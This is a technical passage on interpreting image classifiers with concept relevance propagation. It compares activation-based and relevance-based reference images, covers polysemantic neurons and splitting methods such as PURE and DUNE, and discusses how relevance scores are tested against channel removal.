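The first remedy is to crop each image to the receptive field of the neuron with the highest activation or relevance in the channel. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation. To find it, Achtibat and colleagues give the chosen neuron a relevance of 1 and all others in its layer 0, then propagate this relevance to the pixels with the flat rule. Every pixel that receives any relevance is connected to the neuron, so it belongs to the receptive field. Near the edge of an image, part of the field lies outside the picture, so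 these crops are smaller and often rectangular.

Cropping helps little in high layers, where the receptive field may cover most of the image, or in fully connected layers, where it covers all of it. The second step is therefore to compute the channel's activation-seeded map for the crop, smooth it slightly, and black out the parts of the crop where the map is below a threshold, which Achtibat and colleagues set at 40% of the map's highest value.

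A viewer can misjudge which part of an image matters to a neuron. In one set of reference images, the maps mark the stripes on a bird's breast and the fine, hair-like sparks to the right of a drill, though the eye goes first to a red dot on the bird's head and a bright blue spark on the drill. In another set, a picture of a field of flowers is included only for some red and orange pots near its lower left corner. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the uncropped images misled them too.

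Masking can hide part of what a channel responds to. If the channel responds strongly to a small spot and weakly to a large area of texture, the threshold may remove the texture completely. The threshold is also arbitrary, and viewers cannot see from a masked image how close the hidden parts came to it. The fine outlines need particular caution because, under the z-plus rule, they may come mostly from the lower layers rather than this channel. It is safer to compare the masked images with the plain crops before deciding on a label.

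### How much the choice of method changes the label

ActMax and RelMax usually select different images. Even when both used the sum, which made their results more similar, their sets in VGG-16 overlapped by less than 0.3 on average. In low layers, however, a small overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the labels differ. Thousands of photographs contain a red stripe, so the two methods could choose different photographs that all show red stripes. The overlap is more informative in high layers, where fewer images contain the feature.

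Channel 350, in a late convolutional layer of VGG-16, is a clear case in which the labels differ. The images that activate it most show brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse surface. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight are vehicles, such as "ambulance" and "fire truck", and the other two are "banana" and "artichoke". The three classes with the highest average relevance are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", and the most relevant images are mostly gray. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network uses the channel's response to coarse patterns mainly for reptile scales. Artichokes have a similar pattern and activate the channel more strongly, but the network uses that response less.

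They also compare the top image from each method:

| | chosen by | rank of channel 350 in its layer | share of the layer's absolute relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| alligator | RelMax | 2nd | 5.1% |
| ambulance | ActMax | 27th | 0.8% |

They consider the contribution to "ambulance" insignificant. That may be too strong, since an equal share among the layer's 512 channels would be about 0.2%. The comparison also measures both methods by relevance, which RelMax is designed to maximize. A fairer test would be to switch off the channel in both images and measure the change in each score.

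The weights in the first layer of the bird classifier apply directly to the colours of the image, so they allow a check that does not depend on relevance. ActMax gives green images for both channel 38 and channel 55, while RelMax gives yellow images for channel 55. The weights show that both channels respond positively to green, but that red suppresses channel 38 and blue suppresses channel 55. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so it activates only channel 55 strongly. The ActMax images are correct, since pure green activates both channels most, but RelMax shows a real difference between the channels that ActMax misses.

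*VITAL* (2025) applies a related idea to generated images. Matching a generated image to the activations of real ones can bring in background unrelated to the neuron under study, so *VITAL* multiplies the activations by their LRP relevance for that neuron, which gives less weight to the background.

### A watermark shared by several classes

The most useful application of RelMax in the CRP paper starts from a photograph of a safe. VGG-16 with batch normalization classifies it correctly, but the heatmap marks a horizontal band across the middle of the image, where there is a faint watermark. The network may have learned to recognize safes partly by the text that an image agency prints over its pictures. Achtibat and colleagues call this a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.

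Ranking the channels of one late layer by their relevance within the band puts channel 361 among the highest, along with 203, 454, 414 and several others. The images that activate channel 361 most show thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, and none of them suggests a watermark. The RelMax images, in which the channel is most relevant, mostly show written characters. An investigator who saw only the first set would have labelled the channel "thin white lines" and might have thought it harmless.

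To find out how much the prediction depends on the watermark, Achtibat and colleagues zeroed the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes at each step. The channels contributed to the score for "safe", but the classification didn't change without them, so the network must have had other evidence for this photograph. The classification of a safe that is harder to recognize might still depend on the watermark, but the experiment doesn't cover such images.

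For the photograph of the man in swimming trunks, by contrast, switching off the channels that respond to bare skin quickly lowered the network's confidence in "swimming trunks", so the misleading feature was essential to that prediction.

Achtibat and colleagues next searched for other classes that use channel 361. The classes for which it is most relevant include "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Their images have similar watermarks, some so faint that the researchers mark them with arrows. Conditional maps confirm that the channel's relevance comes from the characters. The search showed that the problem affected several classes in the dataset, not just one photograph, and it didn't require anyone to label the watermarks.

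The channel is also relevant for "puma" and "spider web", where it legitimately responds to whiskers and to the web itself. Deleting the channel would remove the reliance on watermarks but could also make the network worse at recognizing pumas, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest a correction for only the affected classes.

### What a channel detects and what the network uses it for

Channel 361 shows why neither set of images is enough on its own. "Written characters" describes the channel's main use in this dataset, but it wouldn't lead us to expect a response to a cobweb on the door of a safe, as "thin white lines" would. ActMax is often better for predicting how a channel will respond to new kinds of image, because a response that the network hardly uses now may still affect its answer to an unfamiliar image. RelMax is better for finding out what a channel contributed to the decisions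 in a dataset. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both.

Both methods show only the top-ranked images. If a channel has several meanings, all eight images may show the same one, although sorting a larger set into groups can reveal the others. Some neurons also respond to the absence of something in an image, which *What is Missing?* examines. A viewer is unlikely to notice what the reference images for such a neuron all lack, and no crop can highlight it.

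### Testing the labels

Someone who labels a neuron "red spot" after looking at eight images is making a claim about thousands of other images. Researchers have often tested such labels by showing people a neuron's most activating images and asking whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this test measures only recall, the share of highly activating images to which the label applies.

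Their example is a neuron that responds to pets. The test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. Precision is the share of images matching the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both match the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one.

| label | recall | precision | IoU |
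|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet" because the images that would reveal the mistake (the bear, the monkey and the flamingo) are never shown. Reference images have the same weakness. If they all show red birds, we cannot tell from them whether the channel would also respond to a red car or whether it would ignore a red bird with different plumage.

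Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures on neurons from vision and language models. They took a label that fitted each neuron well and made it too general by applying it to random extra images. A good measure should give the new label a lower score. The correlation between label and activation did this for 99.9% of neurons, and recall did it for none. In a second test, they made the labels too specific by removing half of their matches. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. On neurons whose function was known, correlation was also best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones.

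Adding a few random images to the top ones does not solve the problem. With 25 highly activating images and 25 random ones, correlation detected the overly general label for only 60% of neurons. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample seldom contains an image that matches the label but leaves the neuron inactive.

These measures evaluate how well a label predicts *activation*. A RelMax label instead describes how the network uses a channel, so "reptile scales" could describe the use of channel 350 correctly while predicting its activation poorly. Testing a RelMax label would mean comparing it with the channel's relevance across the whole dataset, including images with high, low and negative relevance.

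Studies have relied on the top images partly because of cost. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three people check one label against every image in a dataset would cost about $600. Rater error is also a problem, since the raters in their trial were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, that error rate produces about 129 false matches and only 9 true ones, which obscures the correlation.

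They show raters mainly the images that affect the correlation most, using an image-and-text model that takes little compute to guess which these are, and then correct for the uneven sampling. This reduces the number of images about thirtyfold. Combining the raters' answers with Bayes' rule, which accounts for their error rate, reduces the number of ratings by a further factor of about five. Together, these steps cut the cost of a study from $108,000 to $720. The study compared automatic methods for describing neurons in two vision models. Linear Explanations, which describe a neuron by a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", gave the best results. People usually give reference images a single short label, which cannot express such a sum.

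Top images may also carry less information than they seem to. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) generated explanations from five of the 20 samples that activated each neuron most, then used the explanations to predict the activations for five others from the same 20. For visual neurons, the average prediction score (higher is better) was 0.160, compared with 0.140 for explanations based on five random samples. The difference was larger for neurons that respond to text (0.240 against 0.149). The test is hard because all the samples to be predicted activate the neuron strongly, and the explanation must account for the differences among them. Still, choosing the top images made very little difference for the visual neurons.

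In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people took a similar test. They saw five highly activating images for each of two units, with the activation of every patch printed on the image. The units came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent another network's activations using units that are rarely active. One unit responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Participants named the concept, then predicted the activation of each of 16 patches in ten new images, five of them highly activating and five random. Predicting activations is a stricter test of a label than judging whether it sounds right. But the analysis excluded five participants whose answers for both units were missing or very vague. The results therefore cover only people who gave a more specific answer for at least one unit, and only two units that the researchers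 had selected.

The one larger test of RelMax images with people was part of a study by Achtibat and colleagues. They trained one version of VGG-16 on photographs in which only 30 classes had a black border, so the network could use the border as a shortcut. They trained another version on photographs that all had the border, so it carried no information. Each of the 125 participants saw 14 explanations from a single method and judged whether the border had influenced each prediction.

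| method | correct answers | rated clarity |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax images | 80.9% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 70.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants did much better with CRP and RelMax than with any single heatmap, even though they rated these explanations the least clear. They recognized the border's influence in 89% of the cases where it existed, but ruled it out in only 73% of the others.

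The study does not show how much of this success was due to RelMax. The explanations combined conditional maps for four channels with masked reference images and a written label for each channel. A program suggested the labels, and Achtibat and colleagues improved them where necessary, so participants did not have to interpret the images on their own. No group saw the same maps with ActMax images or without the labels. Adding those two groups would show whether choosing images by relevance helps people understand a channel, or whether most of the benefit comes from the maps and labels.

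## Neurons with several meanings and concepts spread over several neurons

CRP masks channels, but a channel doesn't always match a single concept. A polysemantic channel responds to several unrelated things. For example, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe channel 1660 near the end of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Several channels can also share one concept, either because they detect nearly the same thing or because only their combination is meaningful to a person.

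They mention two possible causes. One is that training puts little pressure on a network to align concepts with single channels. If the next step is linear, we can replace two channels with mixtures of them and adjust that step's weights to undo the mixing, without changing the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, add that nonlinear activation functions, which act on each neuron separately, encourage some alignment without guaranteeing it.

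The other cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has channels. Concepts can share a channel with little harm if they rarely occur together, like a beak and a car mirror, because other channels can indicate which one is present.

A channel with varied reference images may still represent a single concept. Achtibat and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from neurons that represent several facets of one concept, such as red apples, green apples and apples cut in half. The distinction depends on whether the viewer can find an idea common to the images.

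### What happens to the map and the reference images

Suppose a neuron h adds the outputs of a clock detector d and a cauliflower detector v in the layer below, so h = d + v. In a photograph of a clock, d is 6 and v is 0, so all relevance that reaches h continues through d, and the conditional map marks the clock. If the eight reference images happen to show cauliflowers, a reader will conclude that the classifier has mistaken a clock for a vegetable. This wrong label comes from the reference images, not from an error in the backward pass. The mask separates paths through different units, but it does not separate the meanings of a single unit.

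In a kitchen photograph with both objects, d might be 6 and v 3. If h receives 9 points of relevance for the class "digital clock", the map assigns 6 to the clock and 3 to the cauliflower. This also describes the flow correctly, since the cauliflower did raise the clock score through h. Other channels may have lowered the score by the same amount, but that would appear in those channels' maps.

Eight images can easily miss a neuron's second meaning. If a fifth of the highest-ranked images show clocks and the order is random, the chance that the first eight include no clocks is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If a tenth show clocks, the chance is about 43%. But the order is rarely random, and if cauliflowers activate the neuron more strongly than clocks, they can fill all eight places. Choosing reference images separately for each class helps with clocks and cauliflowers, but not with two meanings that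 support the same class.

Spreading a concept over several channels mainly distorts the ranking of channels. If fur contributes 9 points to a score through three similar channels, 3 points each, and grass contributes 5 points through one channel, grass ranks first. The three fur channels take up three places in a list of five, although their maps and reference images are similar, and each one's 3 points understate fur's total contribution.

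A concept that exists only as a combination can be missing from the reference images altogether. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to the colour orange:

| image | stripes channel | orange channel | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| orange | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| tiger | 7 | 7 | 14 |

With enough zebras and oranges in the dataset, no tiger is among the top eight images for either channel, although tigers have the highest sum across the two channels. If the layers above use that sum, looking at each channel separately would not show that they do.

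### PURE: splitting the reference images by what drives the neuron

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, sort a neuron's reference images by the route through which each image activates the neuron. They assume that every single-meaning feature has its own circuit, a set of lower neurons and connections that detects it, and that a neuron becomes polysemantic when several circuits end in it. The method has four steps:

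1. Collect the 100 images that activate neuron k most strongly.
2. For each image, start a backward pass at the neuron's activation and stop one layer below. This gives one number per lower neuron.
3. Group the resulting lists of numbers with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each list to the nearest of a fixed number of group centres.
4. Treat each group as a "virtual" neuron with its own reference images. For a new image, compute the same list and assign it to the nearest centre.

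The score of lower neuron i in the second step is its activation times a gradient:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

In a ReLU network this is a simple form of LRP, so the step amounts to an activation-seeded CRP pass that ends early.

Suppose that four lower neurons detect straight bars, digits, bumps and leaves. Two clock images might give (4, 3, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 1, 0), and two cauliflower images (0, 0, 5, 2) and (0, 1, 4, 3). The neuron's own activation is 7 or 8 in all four images, so it does not distinguish the clocks from the cauliflowers. The lists, however, form two clear groups, with centres at (3.5, 3, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 4.5, 2.5). A new image with (3, 2, 0, 1) is much closer to the clock centre.

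Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layer of three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. These are some of the ResNet-50 neurons they split in two:

| neuron | one group | other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | lipstick | boar |
| 1381 | printed letters | orca |
| 915 | badger | ketchup and mustard on a hot dog |
| 916 | two dogs | bird wings |
| 1506 | white spots on dark round objects | white spots on bird wings |

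Other neurons, such as 1498 (lines) and 712 (coral structure), showed little sign of a second meaning. Neuron 1177 seemed to have three meanings, so two groups were too few.

To measure the benefit, they cropped the reference images to the relevant part and encoded the crops with CLIP, a model that places similar-looking images close together. A good split has small distances within groups and large distances between them. They compared PURE with an earlier method from *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), which groups images by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. PURE separated the crops better in all three networks and for every number of groups tested, from two to five. It came close to grouping the crops directly with DINOv2, a strong image encoder used as a near-ideal reference. The paper shows the size of the gain only in charts, without giving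 numbers.

Activations do worse because they reflect everything in the photograph, including things unrelated to the neuron. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the activations of its layer separated its images by whether they also contained aeroplanes or boats. The backward pass starts at one neuron, so it leaves out most of this unrelated content.

PURE can group images poorly when many reference images come from one class, such as "lacewing" or "buckeye". Their lists are so similar that they form a tight group, and all the remaining images end up in the other. Neuron 271 shows a problem with using CLIP to evaluate the groups. It responds to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, while PURE's scores reflect what they have in common. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be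 to separate images that look different or images that the network treats differently. The second aim is surely the right one for explaining a decision, so agreement with CLIP is an imperfect measure of success. Dreyer and colleagues did not test the groups with people.

When used with CRP, PURE improves the neuron's label but doesn't change the map. The mask still passes all the relevance that flows through the neuron, but when the input shows a clock, the reader sees the neuron's clock images next to it. In the kitchen photograph, PURE would assign the neuron to one group even though both meanings were active. PURE starts from the most activating images, but the same steps would work on RelMax images, which might show which meanings matter for the network's decisions.

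### How many neurons have several meanings

Achtibat and colleagues take the optimistic view that neurons generally convey concepts people can understand, though they acknowledge exceptions such as channel 350.

Later work finds more exceptions. In ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues found that splitting made the reference images look clearly more alike for "a few hundred" of the layer's 2,048 neurons. Three of the five neurons they drew at random looked polysemantic. The improvement seemed smaller in ResNet-34, though they leave a proper comparison of networks to future work. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) considers many neurons in intermediate layers polysemantic and gives a single neuron several labels, such as polka dots and metal texture. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that individual neurons often respond strongly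 to concepts that people see as unrelated.

These findings are more compatible than they sound. A few hundred out of 2,048 neurons is a minority, and Dreyer and colleagues describe most neurons as rather monosemantic (having one meaning). But a minority of neurons can affect most explanations. If 300 of the 2,048 are polysemantic, any given neuron has about a 15% chance of being polysemantic. If an explanation shows five neurons that are no more or less likely to be polysemantic than the rest, the chance that at least one of them is polysemantic is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%.

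No count is exact, because k-means always returns the requested number of groups and someone must decide when a split is large enough to matter. The labels vary too. *PURE* labels neuron 1506 as white spots on dark round objects and bird wings, while Solinsky and Pakhomov describe it as responding to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. "White spots" could pass for one concept, but clocks and birds are clearly different concepts. For neuron 696, *PURE* gives the labels "dog face" and "text/horizontal lines", while Solinsky and Pakhomov give toy-sized terriers and hedge mazes.

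### Masking a group of channels

If several channels share a concept, the simplest remedy is to mask them together. Their relevances then add up, so the three fur channels would have 9 points in total and rank above grass.

To find such groups, Achtibat and colleagues compare where channels respond. Write z_m^q for the grid of activations of channel q on image m, as one long list of numbers. For two channels q and p, they take the k reference images of q and average the cosine similarity of the two grids:

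cos_qp = (1/k) Σ_m (z_m^q · z_m^p) / (‖z_m^q‖ ‖z_m^p‖)

They do the same with the reference images of p and average the two results:

ρ_qp = ½ (cos_qp + cos_pq)

Activations are never negative after ReLU, so ρ lies between 0 and 1. The grids (2, 0, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 2, 0) have a similarity of 1 because both channels respond in the same places and proportions, even though the second responds twice as strongly. The grids (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0) have a similarity of 0. Achtibat and colleagues use 1 − ρ as a distance to plot the channels on a plane, with similar channels close together.

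The measure suits convolutional layers better than fully connected ones. A neuron in a fully connected layer has only one value per image, so the cosine only reflects whether both neurons are active. Two neurons that are active on most images would get a high similarity score even if they detect different things.

Channels with similar activations can also play different roles, as the four button channels showed. If one channel in a group has a relevance of 5 and another −4, they add up to 1 and the group looks unimportant. It is therefore safer to merge channels only if their relevance also rises and falls together, as the study of DNA sequences does when it clusters filters by their relevance scores. Merging doesn't help with polysemantic channels, because any group that includes channel 1660 still mixes clocks and cauliflowers.

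### Masking a direction instead of a channel

The activations of all n channels at one position form a vector a of n numbers. Each channel is one axis of this n-dimensional space. A concept may instead correspond to another direction, as when an equal mixture of stripes and orange represents tigers. CRP can condition on a direction with a small change to the backward pass.

Apart from the flat rule, the LRP rules used in CRP compute a channel's relevance as its activation times a factor from the layers above, Rᵢ = aᵢcᵢ. The total relevance at the position is therefore

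R = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ = aᵀc

For a direction u of length 1, the projection of the activation onto u is (uᵀa)u. The relevance of this part is

R_u = (uᵀa)(uᵀc)

If u is the axis of channel i, R_u equals aᵢcᵢ, so the ordinary channel mask is a special case. For a full set of n mutually perpendicular directions, the relevances R_u add up to R, just as the channels' relevances do.

To continue to the pixels, we treat uᵀa = Σᵢ uᵢaᵢ as an extra neuron whose inputs are the channels. The basic rule divides R_u among them in proportion to uᵢaᵢ, so channel i receives

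Rᵢ←ᵤ = uᵢaᵢ (uᵀc)

From there the usual backward pass takes over.

For example, let a = (3, 1) and c = (2, 1). The channels' relevances are 6 and 1. Now take the directions u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2, which stand for what the channels have in common and how they differ:

| part of the activation | relevance | sent to channel 1 | sent to channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| along u | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
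| along v | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| total | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The totals match those of the channels, so the new units divide up the same relevance differently. The negative entry appears because v has a negative weight for channel 2. The z-plus rule would delete that entry, and the two parts would no longer add up to the original relevance of each channel, so the basic or epsilon rule is the better choice for this extra step.

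A concept can also occupy a subspace of several dimensions. If P projects onto the subspace, the subspace's relevance is (Pa)ᵀc, whichever axes we choose inside it.

### Choosing the directions

Any set of directions at right angles gives a valid division of relevance, so the concepts cannot be identified from the mathematics alone. One approach is to start from a polysemantic neuron and look for better directions near it. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* does this in the classifier Inception V3, using 130 images of each ImageNet class. One neuron's images fell into two groups of underwater scenes, such as coral and scuba divers, and each group gave its own direction. With a looser threshold, the groups merged into one. The paper suggests that concepts may therefore vary continuously, in which case the number of meanings would partly be the analyst's choice.

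Other methods analyze the whole layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the layers above use them. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), from Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, finds the directions u with the highest average relevance (uᵀa)(uᵀc). PCA differs from PRCA much as ActMax differs from RelMax. The same group's disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the space into several subspaces at right angles to each other, chosen so that each receives high relevance on some part of the data. Multi-dimensional concept discovery, from Vielhaben and colleagues, also gives each concept its own subspace.

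Achtibat and colleagues cite subspaces of this kind as units that CRP could use. Dreyer and colleagues object that methods based on directions or subspaces often need concepts defined in advance or only partly reconstruct the activations. CRP can still use a partial reconstruction if we treat the remainder as an additional unit. The relevance of that unit then measures how much of the decision the chosen concepts don't explain.

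### Sparse autoencoder features

Directions at right angles are limited to n per layer, which is too few if superposition packs in more concepts than channels. Sparse autoencoders give up the right angles. They learn a much larger set of directions d₁, d₂, … and write each activation vector as a sum in which few terms are active:

a = b + Σₖ fₖdₖ + e

Here fₖ is the strength of feature k on this input, b is a constant vector, and e is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Multiplying each term by c gives a relevance of fₖ(dₖᵀc) for feature k, bᵀc for the constant and eᵀc for the error. The features account for the whole score only if the last two terms are small, so a list of the top features should include both for comparison.

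Sparse autoencoder features also have problems. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied hundreds of autoencoders for language models and found that the features with the largest share of the activation were less interpretable than the others and more redundant, meaning that different features had almost the same direction. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, just ten features, the most frequently active ones, supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and more than 30% in some autoencoders.

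Making the features sparser did not fix this. For GPT-2 Small, sparser autoencoders had more dominant features in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. Zhang and Wang suggest that stronger sparsity may partly suppress the weaker features and concentrate the computation in a few strong ones, instead of splitting features into finer parts.

Their results are for text and are based on activation rather than relevance, so they may not carry over to image classifiers. If they do, they would affect CRP more than most uses of autoencoders, because CRP shows the most relevant features first, and strongly active features are more likely to be among them. Averages over all features would then make the dictionary look cleaner than the features that appear in explanations.

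### Splitting a channel without changing the network

A sparse autoencoder replaces the activations with an approximation. Hesse and colleagues instead split the channel itself and keep the network's output the same. They first look for channels that matter for two classes. For each class, they average the contributions of the lower channels to that channel, and they call it polysemantic if the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5. For channel 1660, the similarity between "digital clock" and "cauliflower" was 0.47, just below the threshold.

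They then sort the channel's incoming weights into those used mainly for clocks (w₁), those used mainly for cauliflowers (w₂) and those used for both (s). Three new channels replace the old one, with weights w₁ + s, w₂ + s and s. The network adds the first two and subtracts the third:

(w₁ + s) + (w₂ + s) − s = w₁ + w₂ + s

The weights of the three new channels sum to the original weights. Across all polysemantic channels in the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50, the new channel for the concept in the image averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation, while the channel for the other concept averaged −9% or −21%. The third channel was close to 0. The method separates the two concepts well but imperfectly, requires class labels, and handles only two concepts at a time.

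In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) remove both restrictions. For each of the inputs that activate a unit most, they list how much each lower unit contributed. They then group these lists with an algorithm that also determines the number of groups. If a lower unit matters clearly more for some groups than for the others, they divide its weight equally among the subunits for those groups. Otherwise, they divide it equally among all subunits. The subunits therefore add up exactly to the original unit.

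With such subunits, CRP could separate the kitchen photograph into a clock map and a cauliflower map, which PURE cannot do. If the original neuron is h = d + v + s, where s is a shared input, the subunits are d + s/2 and v + s/2. For d = 6, v = 3 and s = 2, their activations are 7 and 4, and the basic rule divides h's relevance between them in that ratio.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with sparse autoencoders and other decompositions on DINOv2, a transformer rather than a convolutional network. Coherence measures the similarity among the 100 images that most activate a unit, and predictability is the correlation between a unit's activation and a prediction from a single concept. The last two columns show results for the network when each method's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

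| units | coherence | predictability | accuracy | variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original neurons | 36.2% | 10.5% | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6% | 8.1% | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9% | 31.8% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2% | 25.7% | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| DUNE | 64.9% | 34.1% | 84.3% | 100% |

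The autoencoder that reconstructs almost everything has less coherent units than the original network, and the more coherent autoencoders lose accuracy. DUNE's design avoids this loss. Its lead in coherence deserves some caution, because the score compares images in DINOv2's representation. When three vision-language models judged pairs of image grids, Semi-NMF, which decomposes the activations into linear components, won 78% of its comparisons, DUNE won 67%, and the best autoencoder won 57%. Even for DUNE, the average correlation in the predictability test is only 0.34, so a one-concept label still misses much of what a typical subunit does.

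DUNE needed only slightly more time and memory than standard autoencoders. It took 436 milliseconds and 577 megabytes per batch of images, while they took 408 to 416 milliseconds and about 558 megabytes. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder took 1,083 milliseconds. DUNE's units were also more consistent across repeated runs on the same data than those of the Archetypal autoencoder, which is designed for stability (91.7% similarity against 86.9%).

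Bağcı and colleagues also used the subunits to change what a captioning model wrote. They asked the model whether an image contained, for example, a cake, found the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes", and suppressed them. At several rates of successful removal, suppressing subunits left more of the other objects in the captions than suppressing original neurons or autoencoder features did. This is better evidence than grids of similar-looking images because it shows that the subunits affect the output in a fairly specific way.

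DUNE so far covers only fully connected layers and convolutions with 1 by 1 filters. ResNet-50 has many of these, but the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the network used in much of the CRP work, have 3 by 3 filters. The subunits can have negative activations, so z-plus would again be a poor rule for the step that joins them. And because DUNE splits each neuron separately, subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept. A ranking by relevance could then list clocks several times, each with part of the total. Bağcı and colleagues suggest pruning correlated subunits, but the result would no longer match the original network exactly. Masking the correlated subunits as a group would keep the match, since it adds up their relevance without changing the network.

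## Testing whether the maps and scores are right

Like DUNE's subunits, conditional maps and channel scores need testing against the network's behaviour, and they can fail in three ways. A channel can have high relevance even though the network would give the same answer without it. A map can mark pixels that have little effect on the channel. And an explanation can avoid both of these errors but still not help its reader judge the network better.

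| question | test |
|---|---|
| Does a channel's score predict the effect of removing it? | switch off channels in order of relevance and record the output |
| Does the map mark the pixels that drive the channel? | change those pixels, or use a network whose filters are known |
| Does the explanation help a person? | ask people about the network's behaviour when the correct answers are known |

Passing one test is weak evidence that a method would pass the others. For example, the test that switches off channels doesn't use the pixel maps, and people can do well with an explanation because of its reference images even if its maps are poor.

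### Why relevance differs from the effect of an intervention

LRP divides up a score the network has already computed, while an intervention changes something and runs the network again. *RelP* (2025) writes an intervention on a component n as do(n ← n(x_patch)), which means overwriting the activation of n with its value for another input, x_patch, and letting the layers above recompute their activations. This is called activation patching, and setting a channel to zero is a simple variant.

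An activation's relevance can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, a = 5 and b = 4. The basic rule gives all 5 points of relevance to a and none to b. But removing a lowers the output by only 1, because the output then equals b. Removing b alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 5.

In the second example, the output is ReLU(a + b − 5) with a = b = 4, which gives 3. Removing either activation makes the sum negative, so each removal lowers the output by the full 3. The effects of separate removals don't have to add up to the output, and here they total 6. The basic rule divides up the output, so its scores must add up to 3. It assigns 4 to a, 4 to b and −5 to the bias.

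The effect of a removal therefore depends on the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by patching a single component generally includes its interactions with other components. The paper studies the part of the language model GPT-2 that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Some components mattered only when others were in a particular state, and patching one at a time either missed them or exaggerated their importance. The same thing happens to b in the first example above. Single removals are thus an imperfect standard for judging relevance, and some disagreements between the two come from the removals.

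We can say more precisely how relevance relates to removal. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation:

estimated effect = (a_patch − a) · ∂f/∂a

If the replacement value is zero, this estimate is −a · ∂f/∂a, which in a ReLU network is the relevance under the basic rule with the sign reversed. Relevance under this rule is therefore a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the activation were set to zero. It is exact if the output depends linearly on the activation between its current value and zero, and can be badly wrong otherwise.

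The accuracy of the linear estimate varies greatly between networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. The estimates for π0.5 increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers, and for one type of input change they predicted the largest positive effect where the measured effect was negative. Neither model is an image classifier, but the results show that a high correlation in one network, such as the 0.92 that Dhamdhere and colleagues found for gradient times activation, does not guarantee a high correlation in another.

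### Channel flipping

Achtibat and colleagues test channel scores by channel flipping, which they call filter flipping. They rank a layer's channels by relevance for one prediction, set them to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant, and record the network's confidence after each step. They then repeat this in the opposite order. They flip channels only for predictions with an initial confidence above 50%. Their main results are for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 (features.28 in PyTorch), averaged over 250 randomly drawn ImageNet images.

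| share | channels that hold this share of the positive relevance | channels removed, most relevant first, when confidence has fallen by this share | channels left, removing the least relevant first, when confidence has fallen by this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 | 4 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 | 3 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 | 2 |

About 300 of the layer's 512 channels play no part in an average prediction. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that a person can get a good overview of a decision from a small fraction of the channels.

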